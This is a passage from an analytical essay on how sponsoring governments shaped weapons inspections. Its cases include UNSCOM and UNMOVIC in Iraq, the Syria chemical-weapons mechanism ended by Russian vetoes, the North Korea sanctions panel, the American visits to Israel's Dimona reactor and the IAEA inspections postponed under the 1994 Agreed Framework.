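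The state under inspection was paying for the inspectors, so they no longer had to ask for donations, and no sponsoring state could cut off their funding by withholding its dues. The inspected state would never have agreed to this without an export ban and a UN-controlled account, and few other inspection bodies could copy the arrangement. It also depended on the Council, which had to reauthorise the oil sales every six months.

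Oil money did not make UNSCOM independent of Washington. UNSCOM had been receiving it for more than a year when Butler called off the raids of July and August 1998, but the inspectors still needed American intelligence and the threat of force, which money could not buy. Secure funding removed one way a sponsor could put pressure on them, but probably not the one that mattered most to Butler.

UNMOVIC concluded that inspectors were better off owning their equipment than borrowing it, partly because they could train on it in advance. It also noted that a gift of money "casts doubt over the independence of the organisation" even when the donor asks for nothing in return.

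### UNMOVIC and the Council

Resolution 1284 also changed how the Council supervised the inspectors. China, France and Russia abstained after months of bargaining. Many of the resolution's ideas came from a panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim, which the Council had asked to suggest a way forward after the bombing of December 1998. *Enforcing WMD Treaties* (Rosenberg 2004) explains that because UNMOVIC's staff were UN employees, Article 100 of the UN Charter barred them from taking instructions from any government.

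The Secretary-General chose UNMOVIC's chairman, subject to the Council's approval. Annan first proposed Ekéus, but Russia, China and France objected, and Blix became the compromise candidate. So permanent members could influence the inspections before they began, by rejecting a candidate whose record they disliked.

Blix worked with a 16-member College of Commissioners, which met every quarter. He had to consult it on important policy questions and on his reports to the Council. UNSCOM's commissioners had met twice a year and sometimes joined inspections. The College's members served as individuals, but UNMOVIC admits that some expressed national views, as most of UNSCOM's commissioners had done.

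The resolution also required the Council to approve a programme of work listing the main disarmament tasks Iraq still had to complete. This was meant to stop the list of demands from growing for ever, which Iraq had accused UNSCOM of allowing. It also gave Council members a chance to remove a subject they did not want the inspectors to pursue.

The Council said it intended to suspend sanctions for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated fully for 120 days. If Blix or the head of the IAEA then reported that Iraq had stopped cooperating, the suspension would end on the fifth working day after the report unless the Council decided otherwise. An inspector's report would therefore have restored sanctions automatically, and no single government could have prevented it. Restoring sanctions carried much less risk than the bombing that Washington had threatened in 1998. The rule was never used because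 Iraq did not let UNMOVIC in until late 2002, and the Council never suspended the sanctions.

The Washington Institute saw Resolution 1284 as a retreat. It thought the Council had limited UNMOVIC's independence and would now concentrate on supervising the chairman when it should have been controlling Iraq. It also reported that some Council members, to placate Iraq, were pressing Blix not to hire experienced arms control specialists, and that he was resisting.

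UNMOVIC thought the College had helped by giving permanent members an informal place, below the level of the Council, to comment on inspections. A government worried about the inspectors' methods could raise its concern there, in front of commissioners from other countries, without having to telephone the chairman privately. The College could only advise, and Blix still chose the sites.

Both descriptions seem right, because they concern independence from different parties. UNSCOM had a loose relationship with the Council as a whole and a very close one with Washington. UNMOVIC depended less on any one government, but the Council supervised it more closely. This was an improvement for an inspector worried about a sponsor's secret requests, but it could easily have been a step backwards for one worried that France and Russia wanted to end the investigation. The evidence is thin, since UNMOVIC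 inspected for less than four months before the 2003 invasion.

UNMOVIC was hard to close. After the invasion, the United States wanted to wind it up, while France and Russia wanted to let it give a final judgement on Iraq or to keep its expertise in some other form, according to the Arms Control Association. Its mandate had no expiry date, so ending it required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. UNMOVIC therefore carried on in New York, with a staff of 60 and a budget of about $12 million a year, studying satellite images of Iraq, which it could not enter. The Council shut it down in June 2007.

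### Russia's vetoes over Syria

The Council gave its next chemical weapons investigators a one-year mandate. In August 2015 it unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM), run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria's civil war. OPCW fact-finding teams could already determine whether an attack had taken place, but not who was responsible. The Council renewed the JIM's mandate for another year in November 2016.

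The short term was a problem even before any veto. The JIM had no permanent staff and took months to become fully functional after each decision, so it could probably investigate effectively for only about half of each year. In that time it found that Syrian government helicopters had dropped chlorine in several attacks, and that the Islamic State group had used sulphur mustard.

On 24 October 2017, Russia vetoed another one-year extension of the mandate of the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM). Two days later, the JIM reported on a sarin attack that had killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun that April. Eleven Security Council members had voted for the extension. Russia, Syria's main ally, said the Council should read the report before deciding. This was a fair argument for waiting a few days, but it did not settle what Russia would do afterwards.

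The JIM concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for the Khan Shaykhun attack. Russia rejected the finding and complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at Shayrat, the air base from which the United States said the aircraft had flown. These were real gaps, though Khan Shaykhun was in a war zone outside the government's control. On 16 November Russia vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate. The Council also rejected a rival text, backed by Russia, that would have required the investigators to redo the case. The next day Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the mandate for 30 days, and it ended.

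Supporters of the JIM took the matter to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 a special session of the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. As when 48 governments dismissed Bustani, the Conference counted only votes for and against, so 82 of the OPCW's 193 members were able to get around Russia. Opponents then had a chance to stop the work by refusing to fund it, but in November the Conference voted by 99 to 27 for a budget that included it.

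The new Investigation and Identification Team belonged to a permanent organisation and did not need the Security Council to renew its mandate. In its first report, in April 2020, the team held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017. Later reports covered attacks at Saraqib and Douma, and one by the Islamic State group at Marea. The OPCW had regained the power to name perpetrators after a gap of about seven months, though it could take up only cases that the JIM had not already decided.

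The team lost access to government-held Syria. The Security Council had ordered Syria to cooperate with the JIM, whose staff visited the country, but Syria called the 2018 decision illegitimate and refused to deal with the new team. The investigators had to rely on witnesses outside the country, satellite images, and samples and records that others had collected. They still reached firm conclusions in several cases, but they could not inspect air bases or question the pilots. Syria opened up to OPCW teams only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

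The team's legitimacy is harder to judge. Russia and Syria argued that the Conference had exceeded its powers under the Convention and intruded on the Council's. The Conference's vote of 82 to 24 was a weaker endorsement than the unanimous resolution that created the JIM, and fewer than half of the OPCW's members voted in favour. But unanimous support did little to protect the JIM once its investigators blamed Syria, Russia's ally. A body that can survive an unwelcome finding has some claim to legitimacy that the JIM ultimately lacked.

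### The end of the North Korea panel

From 2009 the Security Council's Panel of Experts on North Korea, which eventually had eight members, investigated breaches of UN sanctions on the country's nuclear and missile programmes. It was not an inspectorate in the usual sense, because it could not inspect sites in North Korea. It worked from shipping records, satellite images, wreckage and information from governments, and the Council had urged every UN member to help it.

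The Council renewed the panel every year until 28 March 2024, when Russia vetoed the resolution. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia had wanted the Council to agree to an expiry date for the sanctions themselves. It also had a more immediate reason to dislike the panel, which was investigating reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for its war in Ukraine. In the weeks before the mandate expired on 30 April, members of the panel examined debris from a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January and concluded that it was North Korean.

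The sanctions remained in force because they had no expiry date. Russia would have needed a new resolution to lift them, and the United States could have vetoed it. But the monitoring needed a vote to continue, so Russia could end it alone. If the Security Council must renew an organisation's mandate every year, any permanent member can shut down the whole organisation by vetoing the renewal.

In October 2024, 11 states announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The team published its first report in May 2025, on military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and a second in October, on North Korean hackers and IT workers abroad.

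The new team lost less access than the Syria investigators did, because the UN panel had never been able to enter North Korea. The team can still use satellite images, wreckage and its members' intelligence, and Russian or Chinese experts can no longer dilute the reports. But it has no UN mandate to back its requests for information. A neutral country's port authority that used to answer the UN panel's letters may be less willing to answer letters from 11 governments. Russia and China have no reason to answer them.

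The loss of legitimacy is more serious. The panel included experts nominated by Russia and China, so both countries found it awkward to dismiss the findings it did publish. The new team consists of the United States and its close partners, all of which oppose North Korea's weapons programmes. Its evidence may be just as good, but governments that distrust Washington can ignore it more easily. Russia can no longer veto the team's existence, but the team depends entirely on the governments that created it. Nobody outside that group would have a say if they found a report inconvenient.

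## Whose staff and whose information inspectors rely on

Inspectors can check a declared factory with their own instruments, but to find an undeclared one they need clues about where to look. In the early 1990s most of UNSCOM's clues came from governments, which had satellite images, informers and records of what their companies had sold to Iraq.

A government that gives inspectors leads can steer them by passing on only those that point to sites it wants searched. It can often work out where the inspectors will go next because it knows what it told them. It may also expect something in return.

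### Borrowed experts and photographs

Governments seconded almost all of UNSCOM's headquarters staff and inspectors and kept paying them. This helped UNSCOM get its first team into Iraq within two months. According to UNMOVIC, many countries sent their best experts at first and less experienced ones later. Inspectors who knew a site were often unavailable for the next visit, and their replacements spent much of their time learning what UNSCOM already knew.

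People from a few countries held the most important posts. Hatt writes that Britain supplied policy staff for UNSCOM's New York headquarters as well as weapons experts. In Ritter and Sutterlin's *Yale-UN Oral History* (1998), Ritter says UNSCOM asked who in the world was best at each job, and that the answer was usually an American or a Briton. People from other countries got the less important jobs. He also says some team leaders UNSCOM chose for their nationality were disasters. Few states have people with hands-on experience of making chemical or biological weapons, so some imbalance was hard to avoid.

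Ritter worked for the UN until early 1994. When he returned in July 1995, UN staffing rules got in the way of rehiring him, so the US Defense Department paid him. UNSCOM had to ask the American government to extend his contract every six months. Washington could have removed UNSCOM's most troublesome inspector by letting the contract lapse, though it apparently never did. He quarrelled with American officials more than anyone else at UNSCOM did, so a national salary did not guarantee obedience. But Iraq could not tell which inspectors were taking orders from their own governments.

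UNSCOM chose the targets for the American U-2 flights but sent the list to the State Department, which passed it to the Pentagon. The film went from an air base in Saudi Arabia to Washington, where American analysts studied it and gave UNSCOM prints and written reports. American officials could therefore see which places interested the inspectors before any visit.

For more secret material, such as satellite images, inspectors went to Gateway, a briefing centre in Bahrain that the United States had set up with Britain, Canada and Australia. At first the United States let only the Americans see the images. Ritter says the United States let UNSCOM decide who needed to see them, including Russian and French inspectors, after he and his colleagues threatened to stop using Gateway.

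Israel also had information about Iraq and at first sent it through Washington. American rules barred officials from giving the UN an ally's intelligence unless they could confirm it from their own sources, so much of it never reached UNSCOM. UNSCOM and Israel began dealing directly in 1994. Ritter wanted Israeli help because American analysts concentrated on fixed sites, while Iraq was moving material by truck. Ekéus approved the contacts nervously, telling Ritter, "If this gets out, we're dead." From July 1995 Israeli experts studied U-2 film with Ritter.

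In Frontline's *Spying on Saddam*, Ritter says that without Israel UNSCOM would have run out of useful information by the end of 1995. He also says the arrangement made UNSCOM less dependent on American intelligence, which some officials in Washington resented. But UNSCOM still needed written American permission each time it took film to Israel, and Israel's involvement would do even more than America's to discredit UNSCOM in the Arab world.

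### Intercepting Iraqi communications

After Hussein Kamel's defection in August 1995, Ekéus gave in to British and American pressure to let UNSCOM intercept Iraqi communications, according to The Nation. The defectors had described how the units hiding weapons talked to one another. UNSCOM hoped to alarm these units with a surprise search and learn from their messages what they were moving and where.

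In 1996 and 1997 inspectors recorded coded radio traffic with commercial equipment, and experts in Britain, Israel and the United States analysed the recordings. This account comes from American and UN officials in a *Washington Post* article that Klevnas posted to a mailing list. By 1998 UNSCOM was using an American device that sent intercepted messages by satellite to the National Security Agency, the main US eavesdropping agency. The agency passed some of the material back to UNSCOM, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*.

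The United States and Britain reportedly withdrew part of their intelligence support in March 1998. The Nation instead says that Britain withdrew its intelligence monitors in July, when the United States pushed Israel aside and took over the interception. By either account, UNSCOM lost much of its control over the intercepts before Butler cancelled the August raids. After collecting the recordings itself, it now had to wait for whatever Washington chose to return.

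### The disclosures of 1999

On 6 January 1999, three weeks after the inspectors left Iraq, the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services. According to the Arms Control Association's summary of the reports, sources in Annan's office said the information had helped American forces choose targets for the December bombing.

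The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story, saying that at UNSCOM's request it had supplied aerial photographs and installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. In Lippman and Goshko's *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (1999), officials acknowledged that the United States had received intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of their work. They denied that the eavesdropping was part of a joint effort with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

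This defence is plausible, but it would not have reassured Iraq. The same units hid weapons and guarded the president, so recordings that UNSCOM used to learn where a convoy was going could also help the United States find him. The recordings would have contained both kinds of information even if everyone involved had been interested only in weapons.

On 2 March, Gellman published a more damaging story, reporting that American technicians had used UNSCOM's monitoring cameras as cover for an operation UNSCOM knew nothing about. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM had begun sending pictures from the cameras to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. Gellman wrote that the technicians who installed and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas in the equipment to pick up the Iraqi military's microwave transmissions. They had placed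 some relays near important military communications centres.

Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguishes this operation from the interception that the administration had confirmed. UNSCOM knew about the confirmed interception and, according to the United States, had asked for it. If Gellman was right, the United States hid the antennas from UNSCOM as well as from Iraq.

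Gellman relied on unnamed government employees and classified documents. Ritter offers some indirect support. He told Frontline that he once came across what he took to be American intelligence collection under UNSCOM's cover, and suspected that Ekéus had not approved it. He went to Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, who by Ritter's account advised him to stop looking into it. Ritter put his concerns in a memo to Duelfer but did not tell Ekéus because, he said, he was "American, above all else". He also admitted that he might have misunderstood what he saw. If his account is true, it is a good argument against relying on staff from the country supplying the equipment, because a UN contract alone might not have led him to tell Ekéus.

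The evidence is weakest for the claim that UNSCOM's inspections helped an attempted coup. Ritter says that nine covert CIA operatives were on an inspection team in June 1996, while the United States was encouraging units of the Special Republican Guard to stage a coup. The team was trying to inspect that force's sites. A newspaper account cited by CBS News noted that Ritter did not prove all his claims, and he told Frontline that he had no direct evidence that the operatives had misused the inspection. But he believes that Iraq had infiltrated the plot. An Iraqi official who knew of the plot and saw inspectors arrive at the same units' bases would have had good reason to suspect a connection.

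It is also unclear what the UN's leaders knew. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?*, the *Post* reported that Annan had convincing evidence of spying, while the *Los Angeles Times* reported that he had told his staff he knew nothing about it. The Institute for Public Accuracy quoted Butler's answer, "Are we spies? Absolutely not." He could have believed this even if the March story was true, because Gellman reported that UNSCOM did not know about the antennas.

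The disclosures made Iraq's refusal to take UNSCOM back much easier to defend, because American officials had now confirmed some of what Iraq had been saying about spying for years. FAIR notes that Iraqi officials were still calling the inspectors spies in September 2002. The disclosures also made a refusal harder for other governments to interpret, because Iraq might have been hiding weapons or protecting its leader from a coup. But they cannot explain why Iraq stopped cooperating, because it had already barred American inspectors in 1997 and suspended inspections in 1998.

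### UNMOVIC's one-way rule

In March 1999 the panel led by Amorim recommended that inspectors' relationship with intelligence agencies be "one-way only", according to the Acronym Institute. UNMOVIC adopted this rule. Only Blix and one office could receive intelligence from governments. The office's staff could ask about a tip and say what kind of information would help, but they could not give information from Iraq in return.

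Blix wanted UNMOVIC to accept help from intelligence agencies without working for them. In *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, a June 2003 interview in Arms Control Today, he said UNMOVIC had shown that inspectors could do this. But agencies like to hear whether their information was any good, and UNMOVIC concedes that some may have sent less because they would get nothing back. It could not tell how much they held back, or whether they were more worried about leaks.

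Blix received little intelligence at first and asked American officials for more. He got more after the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 in November 2002, giving Iraq a final chance to disarm, and after he had met President Bush. UNMOVIC's one-way rule had not changed, so the increase probably had more to do with what Washington then wanted from inspections. By about January Blix was no longer complaining about the number of sites, but the tips were poor. Inspectors found something in only three cases, and never a weapon of mass destruction. These results do not prove that the rule was harmless, because Iraq had few if any such weapons left to find.

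UNMOVIC also bought commercial satellite images, a source that no government controlled. By 2003 these could show details about 60 centimetres across. UNMOVIC still accepted free flights by U-2 and Mirage aircraft, and the governments flying them presumably kept copies of the pictures, so the one-way rule was probably incomplete. UNMOVIC thought that inspectors' own work in Iraq produced more timely and accurate information than outside sources did. It was praising its own methods, but its experience with the tips supports this view.

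UNMOVIC gave the inspectors it hired several weeks of training and kept a list of specialists from more than 50 countries whom it could call on at short notice. UNSCOM had given its chief inspectors three days' training and everyone else none. Critics complained that UNMOVIC had sacrificed expertise to look independent. It kept only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff, and it admitted that experienced people were so scarce that its field teams and report writers competed for them.

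UNMOVIC's independence may help explain why Iraq opened every site to it, and why Blix thought his relations with Iraq were easier than UNSCOM's had been. But a large American force was gathering nearby, so it is hard to know how much the staffing and intelligence rules contributed.

### How the IAEA uses national intelligence

The IAEA employs most of its own inspectors, though governments also lend it some experts. In 1992 its samples from North Korea did not match the country's account of its plutonium. American satellite photographs appeared to show two hidden waste sites, and in February 1993 Blix, then the agency's Director General, showed the photographs to the Board of Governors, which backed his request for a special inspection. North Korea refused the inspection, objecting that the agency was using an enemy's intelligence. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation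 Treaty, but it suspended that decision in June. Its objection was weaker because the agency's own samples had raised the suspicion before the photographs did.

The agency checks what governments tell it against its own inspections, commercial satellite images and published sources. In March 2003, shortly before the Iraq war began, it told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic, even though the United States, one of its sponsors, had supplied them.

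But the agency cannot check information that governments withhold. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria. The United States waited until April 2008 to tell the agency that it believed the building had been a nuclear reactor. By the time inspectors arrived in June, Syria had cleared the site. Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, publicly criticised the delay.

Governments may also restrict what the agency can do with their intelligence. Some allowed it to describe documents about Iran's suspected weapons work but not to give Iran copies. This protected their sources but let Iran complain that it could not answer evidence it had not seen. Iran has since accused the agency of leaking secrets to Israel.

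### Sensors that all members share

The test-ban treaty gives its members a shared source of information. Its monitoring network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete, and most are already working. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and others test the air for radioactive material. They send their data to a centre in Vienna, which shares the data and its own analysis with every country that has signed the treaty. A small country's scientists can therefore check an American or Russian claim against the same records. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

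No government can decide which other members see the data, but countries operate the stations on their own territory and can switch them off. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian military test site, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data. Russia said that sending it was voluntary, which is true until the treaty enters into force. If several stations in one country stop sending data at once, it will attract attention, but other members still lose the measurements closest to the event.

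The network can detect nuclear explosions because they shake the ground and can release gases that drift across borders. Chemical shells in a warehouse do neither, so inspectors would still need someone to tell them which warehouse to search.

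## Inspections given up or postponed in bilateral deals

A sponsoring state can limit an inspection by settling the terms directly with the inspected state, without pressuring the inspectors. The United States did this with Israel in the 1960s for American scientists' visits to a nuclear reactor, and with North Korea in 1994 for inspections that the IAEA had already demanded.

### Kennedy's terms for Dimona

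Israel began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in the late 1950s with French help. American officials found out in late 1960, shortly before John F. Kennedy became president. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, said the reactor was for peaceful research. American scientists visited in May 1961 and again in September 1962, when they stayed for only 45 minutes. Golda Meir, the foreign minister, later said the Americans had chosen to leave so soon, but the US ambassador, Walworth Barbour, disagreed.

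In April 1963 Kennedy asked for two visits a year. Much of the evidence for what followed comes from declassified documents that the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, has published with the historian Avner Cohen. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Ben-Gurion avoided the request for weeks by writing to Kennedy about Arab threats and asking for security guarantees. Kennedy refused because he thought guarantees would damage American relations with the Arab states. In a letter of 15 June he warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if he could not get reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned before Barbour could deliver the letter, so in July Kennedy sent almost the same text to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol.

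The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel* explained to Barbour why Kennedy wanted a visit every six months. A reactor of Dimona's size, run for peaceful purposes, would take about two years to use up a load of fuel. Operators who wanted plutonium for weapons would change the fuel about every six months, because plutonium becomes less suitable for bombs the longer it stays in a reactor. Scientists who came once a year could therefore miss an entire load. Kennedy also asked for access to the whole site and for a visit that summer, before the reactor started up and parts of it became inaccessible.

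Even these terms were weaker than those of a normal inspection. According to an American memorandum of June 1963, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, the IAEA's minimum system for such a reactor also involved two visits a year, but with far more complete controls than Israel would accept. The US Atomic Energy Commission did not want to send its regular inspectors, because other governments might then suspect them of spying. One of its officials, Algie Wells, acknowledged that visitors who could not check the plant's records could not assure anyone that its material was staying out of weapons.

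Eshkol took more than six weeks to reply. On 19 August he accepted regular visits in principle, including one before the reactor started up, but he did not commit to two a year. George Ball, the acting secretary of state, told Kennedy that this was probably the most the United States could get for the time being (Ball 1963, in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*). Ball also suggested replying as if Eshkol had agreed to everything. In his reply, Kennedy thanked Eshkol and did not mention their differences, and American officials went on referring to six-monthly visits that Israel had never promised.

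### What the visitors did not see

The first visit under this arrangement took place on 18 January 1964. The Israelis said the reactor had started up on 26 December, so the Americans had missed their chance to examine it beforehand. They spent about 11 hours at Dimona and found no sign of weapons work. For future visits they recommended two days on the site, a week apart, so the team could compare notes in between. They warned that even a more intrusive visit would not prove the reactor was only for peaceful use.

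That autumn Eshkol privately asked President Lyndon Johnson to postpone the next visit until after Israel's election in November 1965. The request caused alarm in Washington, according to Cohen and Burr (2021) in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses*. Analysts calculated that two years without a visit would give Israel time to build a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. By then the reactor could have produced 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices. Johnson insisted on a visit soon but agreed that the following one could wait until after the election.

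The State Department asked for at least two days at Dimona, access to operating records, independent measurements and the right to check where any plutonium was. Eshkol refused, saying the Americans had to come as guests, not inspectors, and Washington did not insist. On 30 January 1965 the American team spent ten hours at the site. The Israelis ended the visit before the team had been inside every building, and would not discuss uranium Israel had bought abroad. The visitors still reported that they had seen enough to judge the site and that a weapons programme was unlikely in the near future.

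The reprocessing plant that Washington feared Israel might build was already at Dimona, in a six-storey underground building. Eshkol told senior cabinet colleagues in September 1963, a month after agreeing to the visits, that he was afraid the Americans would find it. According to *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025), Israel finished the plant by 1965 and was producing weapons-grade plutonium by 1966. It reprocessed the reactor's fuel every six months, the interval at which Kennedy had wanted to send scientists. Staff spent weeks preparing the site for each visit. The journalist Seymour Hersh, citing anonymous Israeli sources, reported that staff also showed the Americans a fake control room.

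In April 1967 an American team reported that Dimona had no reprocessing plant and that nobody was building one there. Two months earlier, several Israeli sources had told the US embassy that Israel had such a plant or was about to complete it. The State Department's intelligence office wanted the April team to investigate these claims, though it is unclear what the team knew of them. Burr and Cohen (2024) note in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* that an American intelligence committee had also reported in December 1960 that the project would include a reprocessing plant, but later estimates treated the question as open. About a month after the April visit, just before the Six-Day War, Israel assembled its first nuclear devices.

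Better inspection terms would have helped, but might not have been enough. Cohen and Burr think the United States would have had "a fighting chance" of discovering the truth if it had insisted on full access for two days, sampling and plutonium checks. But they call the failure practically unavoidable, because the United States did not know what France had agreed to supply and underestimated how far Israel would go to hide it. The IAEA's later experience in North Korea suggests samples would have been especially useful, though laboratories could detect much less in the 1960s.

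The visits also risked giving other countries false reassurance. American officials hoped to use the findings to calm Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, who had talked about attacking the reactor. By 1966, an assurance based on the team's report would have been wrong.

### Nixon, Meir and the end of the visits

By 1969 many American officials believed that Israel had a nuclear weapon or soon would. Some, including the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to restrain its programme. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) describes how officials considered using deliveries of Phantom fighters as leverage, but President Richard Nixon declined to use them. In July Israel restricted the American visit to Dimona so tightly that the team could not examine the site fully. Barbour asked Meir, by then prime minister, for another visit but did not get one. The scientists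 concluded that their government was not prepared to support a real inspection.

Nixon met Meir on 26 September. No written record of their conversation is available, but later documents suggest that she promised Israel would neither test a nuclear weapon nor announce that it had one. The White House stopped pressing Israel and later ended the visits to Dimona. It did not tell lower-level officials, and in June 1970 a member of the State Department's Israel desk was still trying to arrange the next visit.

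There was a case for stopping the visits, since they had found nothing for years and Washington would have learned little from another reassuring report. A bomb that Israel neither tested nor acknowledged may also have put less pressure on Arab governments to build their own than an open one would have. The United States had already made its most damaging concession in 1964 and 1965, when it accepted visits that could not settle its main question. But Nixon gave up the chance of better visits, and kept this from officials who might have objected.

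The Dimona visits cannot show how well an international body would have resisted the same pressure, because the United States sent its own scientists under a private arrangement and they reported to Washington. No treaty gave them a right to enter, and no other government had a say in whether the visits continued. An international body might also have missed the underground plant, as the IAEA later missed Iraq's undeclared work. But the visits do show how easily access can be lost when it depends entirely on one government. Kennedy threatened to reduce American support for Israel to get inspections, Johnson accepted a refusal of the terms his officials wanted, and Nixon let the visits end.

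### North Korea's undeclared plutonium

The IAEA had a firmer legal basis in North Korea, where it began inspections under a safeguards agreement in 1992. According to the nuclear analyst David Albright in *Presentations by David Albright* (2000), North Korea declared that it had separated only about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. Inspectors sampled the plutonium, the waste from separating it, and the surfaces around the equipment.

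The proportions of isotopes in plutonium depend partly on how long the fuel was in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch of fuel should match. These samples did not. Albright says the inspectors compared the discrepancy to finding one red glove and one yellow glove, which meant that the match for each had to be somewhere. They concluded that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, perhaps enough for one or two weapons.

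If so, there had to be more waste. The inspectors had already asked to see a suspect building that, according to American information, had two storeys. North Korean officials took them to a coal plant instead, made them wait over a weekend, and then let them into the building without their equipment. The inspectors saw what appeared to be a one-storey military storehouse with freshly moved earth around it, which left open whether it had a hidden lower floor.

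In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. It gave notice that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

The dispute became more dangerous in the spring of 1994, when North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting the IAEA inspect them properly. The rods contained enough plutonium for five or six weapons. Measuring them could also have tested North Korea's claim that most of them had been in the reactor since it first started up. If the claim was false, North Korea might have removed an earlier load and extracted its plutonium.

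The United States increased its forces in the region and drew up plans to bomb the reactor. Albright says that as war became more likely, attention shifted from the missing plutonium to the plutonium in the rods. The idea was to keep North Korea from using the rods for weapons, and to investigate its past later.

### What the Agreed Framework postponed

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. According to the text in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), North Korea would freeze its existing reactors and related facilities within a month, under IAEA monitoring, and eventually dismantle them. In return, an American-led consortium would supply two light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making weapons material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive up to 500,000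 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

The IAEA could monitor the frozen facilities immediately. Its full routine inspections at other declared facilities would resume once North Korea signed a supply contract for the new reactors. According to KEDO, the reactor consortium, North Korea signed in December 1995. But the country did not have to satisfy the agency about its past plutonium production until a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, though it had to do so before receiving key nuclear components.

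The IAEA's Board had backed the demand for a special inspection, but the United States, as one member of the agency, agreed with North Korea to postpone it. The IAEA did not sign the deal, and it kept its legal rights on paper because North Korea remained in the treaty and promised eventually to take all the steps the agency considered necessary to check the country's original declaration.

These inspections depended on progress with the reactors, so every delay in construction postponed them. In 1994 people expected the inspections to begin in about five years. By 2000, Albright thought they would start in 2004. Speaking alongside Albright, Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the used fuel in North Korea for the US Department of Energy, estimated that the key components might not arrive until 2007 and that the first reactor might take until 2010. KEDO also struggled to deliver the oil on time,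 and the US Congress was reluctant to fund it.

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted having a secret uranium-enrichment programme. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, KEDO suspended the oil shipments the next month, and in December North Korea said it would restart its frozen facilities. The IAEA's inspectors left on 31 December without having carried out the special inspection the agency had demanded nearly ten years earlier.

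### For and against the deal

The main argument for the Agreed Framework is that it froze North Korea's known plutonium production for eight years and avoided a war that could have killed a great many people. By April 2000 workers had sealed almost all the fuel rods in steel containers, which the IAEA monitored. A special inspection in 1993 might have shown whether North Korea had enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but it would not have removed that plutonium. The freeze kept the plutonium in the rods, enough for several more bombs, out of weapons.

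The deal also had serious drawbacks. For years, governments dealing with North Korea had to guess whether it already had a bomb. Other governments might have seen the promise of two reactors, estimated to cost $4.6 billion, as a reward for North Korea's earlier refusal of a special inspection. The limits on access also made it hard for the IAEA to look for undeclared work away from the frozen sites, including uranium enrichment. Even with fuller access, the IAEA might not have found the enrichment programme without a lead on its location.

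The record does not show whether North Korea would have admitted the inspectors under any threat or offer short of war. The United States gave up a great deal if more pressure would have worked, but otherwise it gained a freeze by postponing an inspection it could not get anyway. Albright, who wanted North Korea to be more open about its past, thought it had been useful at first to concentrate on future plutonium. His main concern was that the delay had lasted longer than anyone expected.

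### Telling a postponement from a surrender

These cases suggest that postponing an inspection is defensible if inspectors can still learn later what they could learn now, and if neither government can keep moving the date. If either condition fails, the deal may amount to giving up access, even if the text promises an eventual inspection.

The harm from a delay depends on the type of evidence. Buried nuclear waste stays radioactive for a long time, though a state can move it. Documents can disappear in an afternoon, so even the short delays that the Annan memorandum allowed in Iraq could be harmful. Inspectors can reduce the damage by taking samples and installing seals and cameras before the delay begins. In North Korea, Wolfsthal thought that little more evidence would be lost once the fuel rods were in their containers, but some was already gone. North Korea had repeatedly tried to mix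 up the rods while the Americans and the IAEA were trying to keep track of them.

The Agreed Framework did worse on timing because its inspections depended on a construction project that funding problems in Washington or disputes with North Korea could delay. A fixed deadline would have been safer, such as full access by the end of 2000, with oil deliveries stopping if North Korea refused. North Korea might have rejected this in 1994, but the United States would then have had a clearer idea of what it was giving up.

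Setting a date for a postponed inspection is not enough if the inspectors will still be unable to find what they are looking for. Eshkol asked to wait until after an election, which was a clear end point, and Israel did admit another American team in 1966. But that team was no better able to find the reprocessing plant than the previous one.

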